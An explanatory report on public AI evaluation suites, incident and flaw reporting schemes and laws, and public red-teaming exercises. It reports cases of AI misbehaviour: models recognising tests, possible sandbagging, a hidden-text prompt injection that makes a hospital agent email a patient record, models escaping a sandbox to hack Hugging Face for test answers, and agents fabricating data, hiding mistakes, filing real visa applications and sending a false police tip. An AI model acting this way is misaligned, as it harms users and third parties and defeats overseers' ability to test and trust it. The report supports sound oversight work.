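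Even without cheating, a test can become useless through saturation, when models pass nearly every item and their scores are too close to tell apart. If one model fails 2 of 400 items and another fails 4, the second fails twice as often, but the gap is only half a percentage point, with a standard error of 0.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. GLUE, a well-known language benchmark, became saturated within a year of its launch. MLCommons plans to use methods from school and medical examinations to measure how well each prompt separates systems, and to replace prompts that no longer do so.

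Keeping tests secret gives less protection against models that recognise when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that when Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often wrote that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether its goals and behaviour match what its developer intended. Looking for such statements also misses cases where a model recognises a test without saying so.

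A model can notice that a situation looks artificial even if it has never seen the question before. Testers can remove some clues, for example by using realistic files and tasks, and can check transcripts for suspicious behaviour. But a widely shared suite may make the problem worse, because its formats and conventions become familiar even if the questions stay secret. The problem affects tests of tendencies most, since a model might behave well only when it believes someone is watching. Tests of ability can also fail if a model deliberately underperforms.

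Some test items would be dangerous to publish even if developers never trained on them. A test of whether a model can help with difficult virus experiments needs expert questions and correct answers, and the answer key might help someone planning an attack. Removing the answers would reduce the danger, but the questions could still reveal which steps matter. Someone could also use the items to train a model to do the dangerous task better.

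An evaluation suite can only test for problems that its writers thought of. In April 2025, OpenAI's own evaluations missed excessive flattery in GPT-4o, which affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Once someone had noticed this problem, the maintainers of a shared suite could add one test for it that every developer could use.

### Open design, secret items

Like Esposito and Zhang, Truong and colleagues would keep a benchmark's questions, answer keys and scoring rules private, but publish its design, which covers what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. Stanford publishes both the content and the design of its HELM benchmark, which makes HELM easy to examine but also lets developers train their models on the test. Scale AI discloses little of either for its SEAL benchmark, so outsiders have to trust a company that may also have commercial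 ties to the developers it ranks.

The closest precedent is the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Its owner keeps live questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US standards agency, NIST, has likewise tested face-recognition software on sealed data and published the results. AI tests are harder to keep secret than the SAT because a developer could record every question, whereas students remember only a little of an exam.

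In Inspect's terms, the solver, the isolated environment and most of the scoring software could be public, while the dataset and answer key stayed with the tester. Testers would also need to divide the log. They could publish the settings and list each item's result under a code number, which would allow the paired comparison above without revealing any questions. They could later release retired items so that outsiders could check the quality of the old test.

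AILuminate already follows much of this plan. It uses thousands of prompts that ask for harmful content, which would normally trigger a developer's abuse detection, so MLCommons makes agreements with developers to let the prompts through. If an agreement lets a developer identify the test requests, a dishonest developer could give them special treatment.

### Testing without exposing either side

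Bengio and colleagues describe an ideal they call double-blindness, in which the evaluator cannot directly access the model's parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and the developer cannot find out exactly which tests the evaluator runs.

One approach would use a sealed computing environment that neither the developer nor the tester could open. The developer would load an encrypted copy of the model, and the tester would load encrypted test items. Before either released a decryption key, both would check a digital certificate proving that the environment contained only the software they had agreed on. The test would then run inside. The tester would receive the transcripts and scores, the developer would receive a summary, and the environment would erase everything else.

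Open software helps because both sides can read the code that will handle their secrets. Unlike X-Road, the arrangement would have to protect each side from the other during the exchange.

Several problems remain:

- The developer might load a different model from the one it sells. The tester would need a way to match the two, such as a digital fingerprint checked again after release.
- A hacking test may need internet access, which creates a route for information to escape.
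- A developer that receives only a summary may struggle to fix a failure. The tester could supply similar practice items, though these would reveal something about the secret ones.
- The model could still recognise that it was taking a test.

Bengio and colleagues judge that secure methods are possible but that practice lags behind. Engineers still have to build efficient systems, and testers have to decide how much access each evaluation requires. Deeper access allows closer scrutiny, so a sealed system that only let testers question a model and read its answers would protect secrets but limit what they could examine. The system could allow closer scrutiny by also running agreed checks on the model's parameters without showing the parameters to testers.

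### The Trusted AI Commons

The AI summit that India hosted in New Delhi from February 16 to 21, 2026, included a plan for the Trusted AI Commons, an open, federated repository of evaluation tools, benchmarks, red-teaming frameworks, auditing instruments and methods for reducing bias. Contributors to a federated repository can keep control of their own tools while a common system helps others find them.

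CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, gives the fullest description of the Commons. India hosts a small secretariat, an informal steering group meets twice a year, and volunteers contribute the tools, which countries can adapt to their own rules. As of February, UNICEF and 22 countries had endorsed the plan, including Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and Britain. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, had not. The Commons is open to everyone but is meant particularly for countries with few resources.

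It imposes no duties, and neither does the wider summit agreement, the New Delhi Declaration, which 91 countries and international organisations endorsed. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles".

The Commons began with an agreed structure and a search for tools to put in it. India's IT ministry listed the Commons among the summit's achievements, according to Asianet Newsable's *New Delhi AI Declaration Grows to 91 Signatories with 3 New Nations*. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still called it "forthcoming" when inviting submissions of open-source tools, due by March 31. Britain's institute, Mozilla, the French AI company Mistral and ROOST joined the call. The organisers planned to use the submissions for both the Commons and the OECD's existing catalogue of tools.

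The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* includes Inspect, but the entry has no examples of its use, and the OECD states in a disclaimer that it does not vet or endorse the tools. It would therefore be better to judge the Commons by how many of its tools have active maintainers, how many governments have run them, and whether any government has changed a purchase or a rule because of the results, rather than by how many tools it lists.

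The plan fits India's wider approach. The AI Governance Guidelines that its IT ministry released in November 2025 encourage using AI with digital public infrastructure, and rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures. They also propose a national incident database. The Commons borrows one feature of India's digital infrastructure, the shared components on which others build services, but its secretariat lacks the binding powers of UPI's operator.

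Of the five tests drawn from the G20 definition, the Commons does best on equitable access and open standards, at least in its design. It is weak on governance by public rules because its steering group is informal, and because use is voluntary, it may not reach the most important models. For now it looks more like a collection of digital public goods than infrastructure. CPPR still sees value in making governance possible where there would otherwise be none. A country with no testing programme gains something from free tools even if nobody has to use them.

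### Do poorer countries and less-tested languages gain?

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, uses "assurance divide" to mean the gap between countries that can check AI systems and those that cannot. Its *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India’s AI Impact Summit* notes that governments are increasingly promoting the use of AI. This makes the divide more important, because systems may spread faster than the local ability to test them.

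Language is the easiest part of the gap to measure. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and developers rarely carry out safety training in languages other than English, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The forum represents leading AI developers, so the industry itself acknowledges these limits.

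An overall failure rate can hide poor performance in one language. Suppose a suite has 380 items in English and 20 in Tamil, and a model fails 5% of the English items but half of the Tamil ones. Its overall failure rate is only 7.25%. The Tamil result would be alarming, but with so few items its standard error is 11 points. Testers need a separate score for each language and enough items in each to make that score reasonably precise.

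Translation alone doesn't provide those items, because harmful content differs between cultures. IMDA's guide classifies AILuminate as a test of content that is harmful or illegal in a "Western context", and lists separate tests for Singapore and Southeast Asia as in development. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* describes a pilot set of more than 7,000 prompts combining text and images, in languages including Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. Native speakers check the prompts, which are written specifically for each culture. Staff from Microsoft and Google DeepMind lead the project, with partners including IIT Madras and government bodies in Singapore and South Korea.

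Sharing works better for some kinds of test than for others. CPPR gives the example of Nigeria or Tanzania using shared benchmarks to check whether an AI system for government procurement is fair. But IMDA recommends no standard benchmark for biased decisions, because what counts as fair depends on the decision and the people affected. Nigeria could reuse the software and the method, but its own officials and citizens would have to decide what counts as fair and supply suitable test cases.

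Many African languages face a further obstacle because the models that answer AILuminate's prompts and the models that grade the responses do not cover these languages well enough, according to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*. MLCommons is working with Masakhane, a grassroots network of African language researchers, to find out which languages are ready for a future benchmark.

People could grade the responses instead, but at two minutes each, 12,000 responses would take 400 hours for one model in one language. A sample of 400 would take about 13 hours and give the 1.5-point standard error calculated earlier, which is small enough to reveal a serious failure but too large to rank similar models. Free software removes one cost of testing in Yoruba or Amharic, but somebody still has to pay speakers to write the tests and grade the responses.

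## How would a public system for reporting AI incidents and flaws work?

People who use, study or attack AI systems find problems that evaluation suites miss. Each discovery could help test writers, other users and every developer whose model has the same weakness, but most discoveries don't reach all of these people. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting schemes run by developers, security agencies and public databases, and consulted 49 experts. The schemes use different forms and accept different kinds of problems, and even experienced researchers often don't know where to send a report. There is little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

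### One flaw in three companies' models

Suppose a researcher is studying an AI agent that reads and files a hospital's incoming letters. The researcher hides a sentence in a test letter, in white text on a white background. The agent treats the sentence as an instruction and emails a dummy patient record to an outside address. The same sentence works on agents built on two other companies' models. Longpre and Appel note in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that flaws often carry over between similar systems.

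The researcher starts by filling in a form. In FLARE-AI, the open-source reporting system that Longpre and colleagues designed, the form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Anyone who answers "yes" to the last question gets directions to the proper authorities and cannot submit the material, because possessing it may be a crime. The researcher answers no, yes and no, and so sees further questions about malicious use. The form has up to 30 questions, but only six are compulsory.

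The optional answers help whoever has to fix the flaw. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, its version, the user's location and the product the user reached it through, but most existing forms collect only the model's name. Longpre and Appel also recommend stating how often a flaw appears. If the hidden sentence works in 18 of 50 attempts, its success rate is 36%, with a standard error of 6.8 percentage points. At that rate, a developer who tries the sentence five times has about a one in nine chance of seeing it fail every time, and might then wrongly dismiss the report.

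Next, a coordinator looks for duplicates. A bank may already have reported the same trick in an invoice, and merging the two reports would show that the problem extends beyond hospitals. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) gives an example from aviation, where air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in a US database of aircraft striking wildlife and added information to another 7% that other sources had also reported.

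The coordinator then rates the flaw's severity, which may differ between the three companies. The flaw is dangerous in an agent that can send email without asking, but much less so in a chatbot that only displays text. Academic researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted also wanted ratings to separate harm to individuals from harm to society. A leaked medical record seriously harms one patient, while a flaw that slightly distorts answers about an election may affect millions of people without an identifiable victim.

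All three developers and the hospital's software supplier receive the report privately on the same day. The supplier may be able to act fastest, by removing the agent's permission to send email. Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would route such reports, including to data suppliers, sites that host models, and government agencies. If one of the models is free to download, its developer can release a corrected version but cannot change the copies that other people already run.

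Each company then has a deadline for a fix. In software security, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, and Google's Project Zero gives suppliers 90 days. Deadlines for AI are harder to set. A developer might block the exact sentence within a day, but the model could still be vulnerable to a reworded version, and retraining it could take months. The researcher should therefore test the fix with new wordings. The three companies also need a common publication date, because if the first to finish published the details, attackers could use them against the other two.

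On that date, the coordinator publishes an entry with a permanent number, the models and versions affected, and what each company has done. The sentence that triggers the flaw can stay private for longer. Analysts can compare the entry with others. If 30 of a year's 200 reports involve agents that read outside documents and can also send email, the best remedy may be to require a person to confirm those emails, whichever model the agent uses. The maintainers of a shared evaluation suite could also write test items based on the flaw, worded differently so that blocking the original sentence isn't enough to pass.

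### What exists now

Each of the main schemes covers part of this sequence. The AI Incident Database is a public archive run by a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. The OECD's monitor gathers news stories about AI harm. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, runs an incident-sharing programme for security teams. FLARE-AI and the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) both date from summer 2026.

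| | Who may report | Is the reporter's identity protected? | Who checks reports | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Anonymous reports allowed | Its editors | Edited incident records |
| OECD monitor | Software collects news stories; there is also a form | No anonymity on the form | Software classifies the stories | Classified incidents |
| MITRE | Anyone with an incident to share | No anonymity toward MITRE | MITRE | Nothing; participants receive anonymised data |
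| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Anonymous reports allowed | Whoever receives the report | Nothing, unless a recipient publishes it |
| SAFE (draft) | Member organisations | Reports are confidential | The exchange | Preliminary reports and security advice |

The AI Incident Database groups reports of the same event under a single incident. It recorded 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than for 2023, according to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*. That increase could reflect more harm, wider use of AI or more press attention. The OECD monitor, which started in 2023, depends even more on the press, because its software can only find incidents that journalists have covered. Wei and Heim consider the independent databases a good first step, but find that they often lack the details needed to prevent a repeat. Companies hold the system logs, but most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from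 civil society.

Longer forms capture more of those details but discourage people from reporting. MITRE's form has 53 fields, the most in the survey, and OpenAI's form for security flaws has seven. A researcher who reported the hidden-text flaw separately to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, CERT and the AI Incident Database would have to fill in at least 37 required fields, compared with six in FLARE-AI.

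FLARE-AI produces one report in a format that other organisations' software can read, suggests recipients based on the models named, and lets the reporter choose among them. Like the operator of Estonia's X-Road, it connects organisations without keeping their records. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the system at its launch on July 1, 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. FLARE-AI's designers had not yet measured whether it led to more reports or faster fixes. Because FLARE-AI stores nothing centrally, it cannot by itself find duplicates, enforce a deadline or look for patterns.

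The proposed SAFE Working Group would do more of the analysis. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, drafted the proposal, and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened it for comment on August 4. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report when an AI system enters another organisation's computers without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the probing is unauthorised. They would also have to report certain near misses and preserve the prompts, logs and permissions involved. An operator's belief that the environment was simulated would not be an excuse.

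| Time limit | What a SAFE member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure |
| 4 business days | Send the exchange a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Report progress on remedies |

SAFE would look for repeated failures and could publish tests and detection rules based on them, which would give evaluation suites a steady supply of real cases. Channel Dive reported that OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance, so its reach is uncertain. Government agencies could attend only as observers, without control. By the G20 tests, SAFE does well on open standards and poorly on governance by public rules.

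### Who must report, and to whom?

California's SB 53 has required reports since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who receives reports | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
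| California SB 53 | In force | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | In force | European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases |

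Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In California, both developers and members of the public can report, through a confidential portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state will publish anonymised, aggregated information each year from 2027, and its attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to a summary of the law by the firm McGuireWoods (2025).

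New York will also take reports from the public. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), penalties can rise to $3 million for repeat violations, and the largest developers must share the new office's running costs. From 2028, the office will give the governor and legislative leaders an anonymised yearly report. Incident reports can be brief. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. These details are enough to alert an official, but someone trying to reproduce a flaw would need more information.

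The two states use nearly the same narrow definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers the theft or alteration of a model's parameters and loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must materially increase catastrophic risk.

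A case in July 2026 showed the limits of this definition. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models broke out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems in search of the test's answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI had linked it to the test. According to Mission Local, a state official said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. New York's law probably would not have covered it either. The committee's chair said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

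OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September it published its own framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that its agents had made up data, put files on the public internet without permission and hidden mistakes. Such disclosures are useful, but each company decides which incidents to include, so a company that reports none may still have had some.

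In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers may follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Hugging Face attack fits the five-day category more closely than it fits anything in California's law.

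Article 73 of the EU AI Act creates a separate duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems. It would cover an AI medical device that harmed a patient. However, an amendment has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a hospital incident is more likely to reach a regulator through existing medical device rules.

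None of these duties would have covered the hidden-text flaw when the researcher found it, because it had harmed nobody. Governments can learn about disasters through laws like these, but preventing disasters also requires reports of flaws and near misses.

### Plans in the United States and India

The US government began building a federal reporting process in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live government website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the practice version failed to load. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing a process. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes these steps and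 the voluntary guidance that NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a day later.

The guidance introduces the term "control incident" for cases in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. The term is broader than the usual "AI incident" because it includes cases that affect nobody outside the company. The visa applications appear to qualify, but the hidden sentence in the hospital letter would not, because an attacker supplies the instruction. Developers can also report near misses to the three agencies. Under the guidance, they should keep tamper-resistant logs, and find root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system.

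A federal hub would spare developers from filing similar reports in every state. New York's law already lets its regulator recognise a federal standard that is at least as strict, and developers that follow that standard need only send New York copies of their federal reports.

Congress has been slower. A bill introduced on June 25 would require developers of advanced models to report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, including one that would require incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The federal process therefore relies mainly on executive demands and voluntary guidance, which a later administration could drop.

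India plans to create a national database of AI incidents. In January 2025, a subcommittee advising the government recommended that the database help to reduce harm rather than serve as an enforcement tool, and suggested that CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, maintain it. The AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 retained the proposal for a database. It could fill a gap, since Longpre and colleagues consulted mainly North American and European organisations when they designed FLARE-AI. If India used a format compatible with FLARE-AI, a report of a fault first noticed in Tamil could reach a developer in California without anyone filling in a second form.

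### Lessons from aviation

SAFE's supporters cite the Aviation Safety Reporting System as their model. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, started the programme in 1975. In 1976 it gave NASA the job of receiving and analysing reports, since people would be more candid with an agency that could not punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before a report enters the database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The system has received more than two million reports.

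SAFE promises confidentiality but has no comparable legal protection. The TinyFish technology newsletter *flight recorders without immunity* points out that regulators and injured parties would keep their legal rights, so the logs a company preserved for others to learn from could be used against it. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" from companies, but their willingness to join a draft scheme is weak evidence that they would report an expensive failure.

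Copying aviation's rules would not be enough either. NASA receives reports mostly from individuals, such as pilots, cabin crew and controllers, each of whom is one among many thousands. SAFE would receive reports from organisations, and only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a report about an agent escaping from a hacking test might identify its developer even with the name removed. California's and New York's anonymised summaries will have the same problem.

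Reporting channels for individual engineers, contractors and hospital staff would be closer to the aviation model. Wei and Heim found that the FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. They recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people when information is scattered, as it is with AI. For example, an engineer may notice that a model evaded its monitor, and a nurse may notice that it left out an allergy.

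### Lessons from the CVE catalogue

Software security offers a precedent in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, a shared catalogue that has given publicly known flaws permanent numbers since 1999. Before then, two companies could describe the same flaw under different names without realising it. MITRE runs the programme with US government money, and hundreds of authorised organisations assign numbers to flaws within their own areas. Anyone may use the numbers, so security tools from competing companies can refer to the same flaw by the same number.

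AI flaws don't fit this system as well. When many products contain the same faulty software, one number and one fix can cover them all. The three models in the hospital example share no faulty code, but they have a similar weakness because their developers trained them in similar ways. Each model needs its own fix. An AI catalogue could give the general flaw one number and each affected model a sub-entry with its own severity and status.

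CVE also shows how a shared system can depend on one funder. On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned that its US government contract to run the programme would expire the next day. CISA extended it by 11 months at the last moment. Within weeks, supporters announced a nonprofit foundation to secure the programme's future, and the EU opened its own vulnerability database. A second database reduces dependence on the US government, but only if both databases keep using the same numbers to identify vulnerabilities.

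Assigning a CVE number to a flaw also takes less work than analysing it. NIST runs a separate National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries. In February 2024 NIST cut back this work sharply, and unanalysed entries piled up. By March 2025 it had returned to its earlier pace, but the backlog was still growing because submissions had risen by 32% in 2024. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry and gave priority to flaws that attackers were already using and flaws in software important to the government.

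An AI reporting system would face the same problem, and probably sooner. Many AI flaws appear only some of the time, so checking a report may require dozens of attempts on several models. Programs can also generate plausible reports in bulk. The analysis budget therefore needs to grow with the number of reports, and the coordinator needs a published rule for which reports to examine first. Making the form easier to fill in, as FLARE-AI does, will lengthen the queue unless someone pays for more analysts.

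### Should reporting be compulsory?

Because reporting a failure mostly hurts whoever reports it, voluntary schemes will tend to miss the most embarrassing cases. A legal duty gives companies more reason to report, though not always much more. California treats a developer as large once its annual revenue reaches $500 million, and the state's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of that. The penalty alone would not persuade a company to report if it expected a lawsuit to cost far more and thought regulators were unlikely to find out.

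Mandatory reporting has drawbacks too, because a company threatened with punishment has reason to read the definition narrowly, let lawyers write the report and leave out anything not required. Wei and Heim looked at nine safety-critical industries and found that a single reporting system was rarely used both to learn from failures and to hold companies responsible for them, because fines discourage the candour that learning requires.

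Two linked systems would suit AI better than one. A regulator would receive compulsory reports of deaths, serious injuries, major security breaches and loss of control over a model, whether or not the model was being tested. A separate body with no power to punish would receive confidential reports of near misses and ordinary flaws, and could protect people who reported them promptly. As in aviation, the protection would not cover serious harm or crimes. Otherwise, companies could use a confidential report to avoid a compulsory one.

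Reporting deadlines start only after somebody has noticed a problem. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer recounts that the company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, and New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened, so neither would have shortened the roughly two months when nobody noticed. A reporting law should therefore also require companies to monitor their agents and to state when each event occurred, when they detected it and when they told those affected.

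### How much should become public?

Publishing reports warns users, lets outsiders check whether companies fixed a flaw, and shows whether regulators are doing their job. It can also help attackers and plaintiffs. A candid report may record what engineers knew and which safeguards failed, and Hoefer notes that this information could be as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent another incident.

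Keeping incident reports fully secret would make companies more candid, but people harmed by a model would have less chance of compensation. US aviation law offers a partial solution. A court hearing a claim for damages cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident, but the underlying facts remain available. Lawmakers could likewise keep a company's analysis of an AI incident out of court while giving the people harmed access to the logs.

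The risk of misuse depends on how the system stores its records. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason FLARE-AI does not keep one. But analysts need access to the reports to find patterns in them. A coordinator could hold each flaw's description, severity and status, while the researcher and the affected developers kept the working attack. Anyone who stole the central database would then learn that agents had trouble with hidden text, but would not have the text used in the attack.

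Published incident counts also need context. Suppose one model has 10 million users and 40 reported incidents, and another has 1 million users and 10 reported incidents. The first has more reports in total but only 4 per million users, compared with 10 for the second. Even those rates may mislead if the second company makes reporting easier. A public database should therefore publish usage figures and the source of each report beside the totals, and regulators should not rank developers by the number of reports alone.

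## Can red-teaming be a public service?

Red-teamers deliberately look for problems, while incident reports depend on someone coming across them. A government could pay for red-teaming, but skilled red-teamers cannot work for everyone at once, as test software can.

Red-teamers depend on developers for access, and the most revealing tests may need an unreleased model or one with its safeguards switched off. Automated attacks also need computing power. Outsiders need permission or legal protection, because attacking a product can break its terms of service. On a few subjects, such as nuclear weapons, testers may need a security clearance, since they may have to compare a model's answers with classified information to judge how dangerous they are. An open service would have to leave those subjects to closed government teams. Some of these teams also run simulated networks for testing models'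 hacking skills.

### Three ways to search for flaws

In an open red-teaming exercise, anyone who meets a few basic conditions can try to make a model fail. At the hacker convention DEF CON in August 2023, participants looked for 21 kinds of flaw in models from eight developers. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) describes a student there who asked a model about her small home town in India and got a generic answer with no local detail. No expert panel could include someone from every such town. Short exercises also suit testing everyday uses. At a 2025 workshop described in the Integrity Institute's *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (2025), advocates, academics and regulators role-played conversations with a "virtual therapist" and a history tutor. But participants in a short exercise are unlikely to find flaws that take specialist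 knowledge or weeks of work to uncover.

A standing pool consists of experts whom a developer or government has vetted in advance. OpenAI set up such a network. A doctor in the pool might notice medical advice that would be marked correct on an exam but would endanger a patient. Faculty's *Beyond manual red teaming* points out that experts can explore only a few conversations in depth, and that two experts starting from the same question may soon go in different directions. Their results are therefore hard to compare across models. Faculty sells an automated alternative, but these limits would apply to any small team. A pool also misses problems outside its members' knowledge.

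Automated tools use one model to write attacks and often another to judge the responses. They are best at finding rare failures and at repeating old attacks after an update. Suppose a flaw appears in one of every 10,000 attempts. A group of thirty people making ten attempts each has about a 3% chance of seeing it, while a program making 100,000 attempts is almost certain to. But a program that writes only in English will never find a flaw that appears only in Khmer. The judging model can also be biased, and may share the blind spots of the model it judges.

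People are therefore most useful for working out what to look for. In Digital Watch's *Driving Social Good with AI* (2026), a panel transcript, Mala Kumar of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence recalls a Nigerian healthcare organisation that wanted a benchmark but could not say whether it was worried about false answers in Yoruba, bias in Hausa or something else. Kumar advises red-teaming first and building the benchmark from the failures. A program could then test thousands of variations on those failures.

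### Three public exercises

Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) make the fullest proposal for a public model in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. They argue that most people able to red-team at scale work for AI developers, that companies building applications on models may lack the means or the will to do it, and that public bodies have seldom thought it their job. They therefore propose that public bodies organise exercises with application developers and recruit participants widely. The proposal draws on three exercises from late 2024, all run with Humane Intelligence.

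NIST was the partner in the first, which took place online in September and October. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol, and 457 people did. The organisers invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as programmers. Participants attacked three language models in three tasks:

- A television guide was supposed to avoid spoilers, which stood in for private or dangerous information.
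- A meal planner was supposed to respect dietary needs, which stood in for the risks of personalised AI, such as harmful bias.
- A travel planner was supposed to give accurate directions, which stood in for any system that confidently states falsehoods.

These harmless substitutes let members of the public practise without handling dangerous material. But someone who can extract a plot twist may not be able to extract a weapon design, and a model's safeguards for the two may differ.

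Participants also succeeded if they made an application withhold information it was allowed to give (NIST, 2025). This rule stops a system from looking safe by refusing everything. Afterwards, participants recorded how many attacks they tried, how many worked and how much effort they needed.

Seven annotators then judged 508 conversations, some of them from ordinary users or fixed lists of prompts. Asked whether the application had broken its rules, they answered "yes" 185 times and "no" 445 times, and could not tell in another 111 cases (15% of the times they reached the question). Red-teamers were not always better than a fixed list at exposing problems. On NIST's ten-point scale, where higher means riskier, the travel planner scored 0.72 with fixed prompts and 2.88 with red-teamers, but the meal planner scored 6.30 with fixed prompts and 3.39 with red-teamers. The meal planner's fixed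 list had only eight prompts, so its result may reflect a few awkward questions.

The second exercise took place in person at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in October. The organisers drew the team from the 30 highest scorers in the online round. Four companies had applied to have their products tested. The red-teamers attacked these products using six risk categories from a NIST framework and judged whether the categories were useful.

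The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, citing WIRED, reports that about 40 researchers took part in the study and found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards. They also found some of the NIST categories too vague to apply. The government never published the report. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration.

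Singapore's IMDA organised the third exercise, on cultural bias in four models. According to its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, 54 experts from nine countries attended in person and more than 300 people took part online. Before the test, the experts agreed on the main stereotypes to look for in each country. India's group added caste to the standard categories and South Korea's added physical appearance. Participants then wrote as ordinary users would, without trying to trick the models. They earned points for covering many categories, writing several different prompts in each, and getting a biased answer from a single message.

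In half a day, participants recorded 1,335 successes. About 86% took a single message, and 69% were in a language other than English. Bias was clearly easy to find, but the scoring rewarded single messages and some participants were more fluent in their regional language, which may partly explain those percentages. IMDA calls the results "indicative signals". Its summary gives no separate figures for the four models, so a buyer could not use it to choose between them.

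Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom worked for the organisers, conclude that most countries or regions developing AI could run such exercises. In their short paper, they do not say which parts failed. The reports on the separate exercises are more candid. NIST did not decide which answers would measure which quality until testing had finished, and plans to do this at the design stage in future. IMDA found that people disagree about what is harmful, so annotators need training and a written guide for each country. It also found human testing and annotation so demanding that it is looking for ways to automate them.

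### What happened when Singapore repeated it

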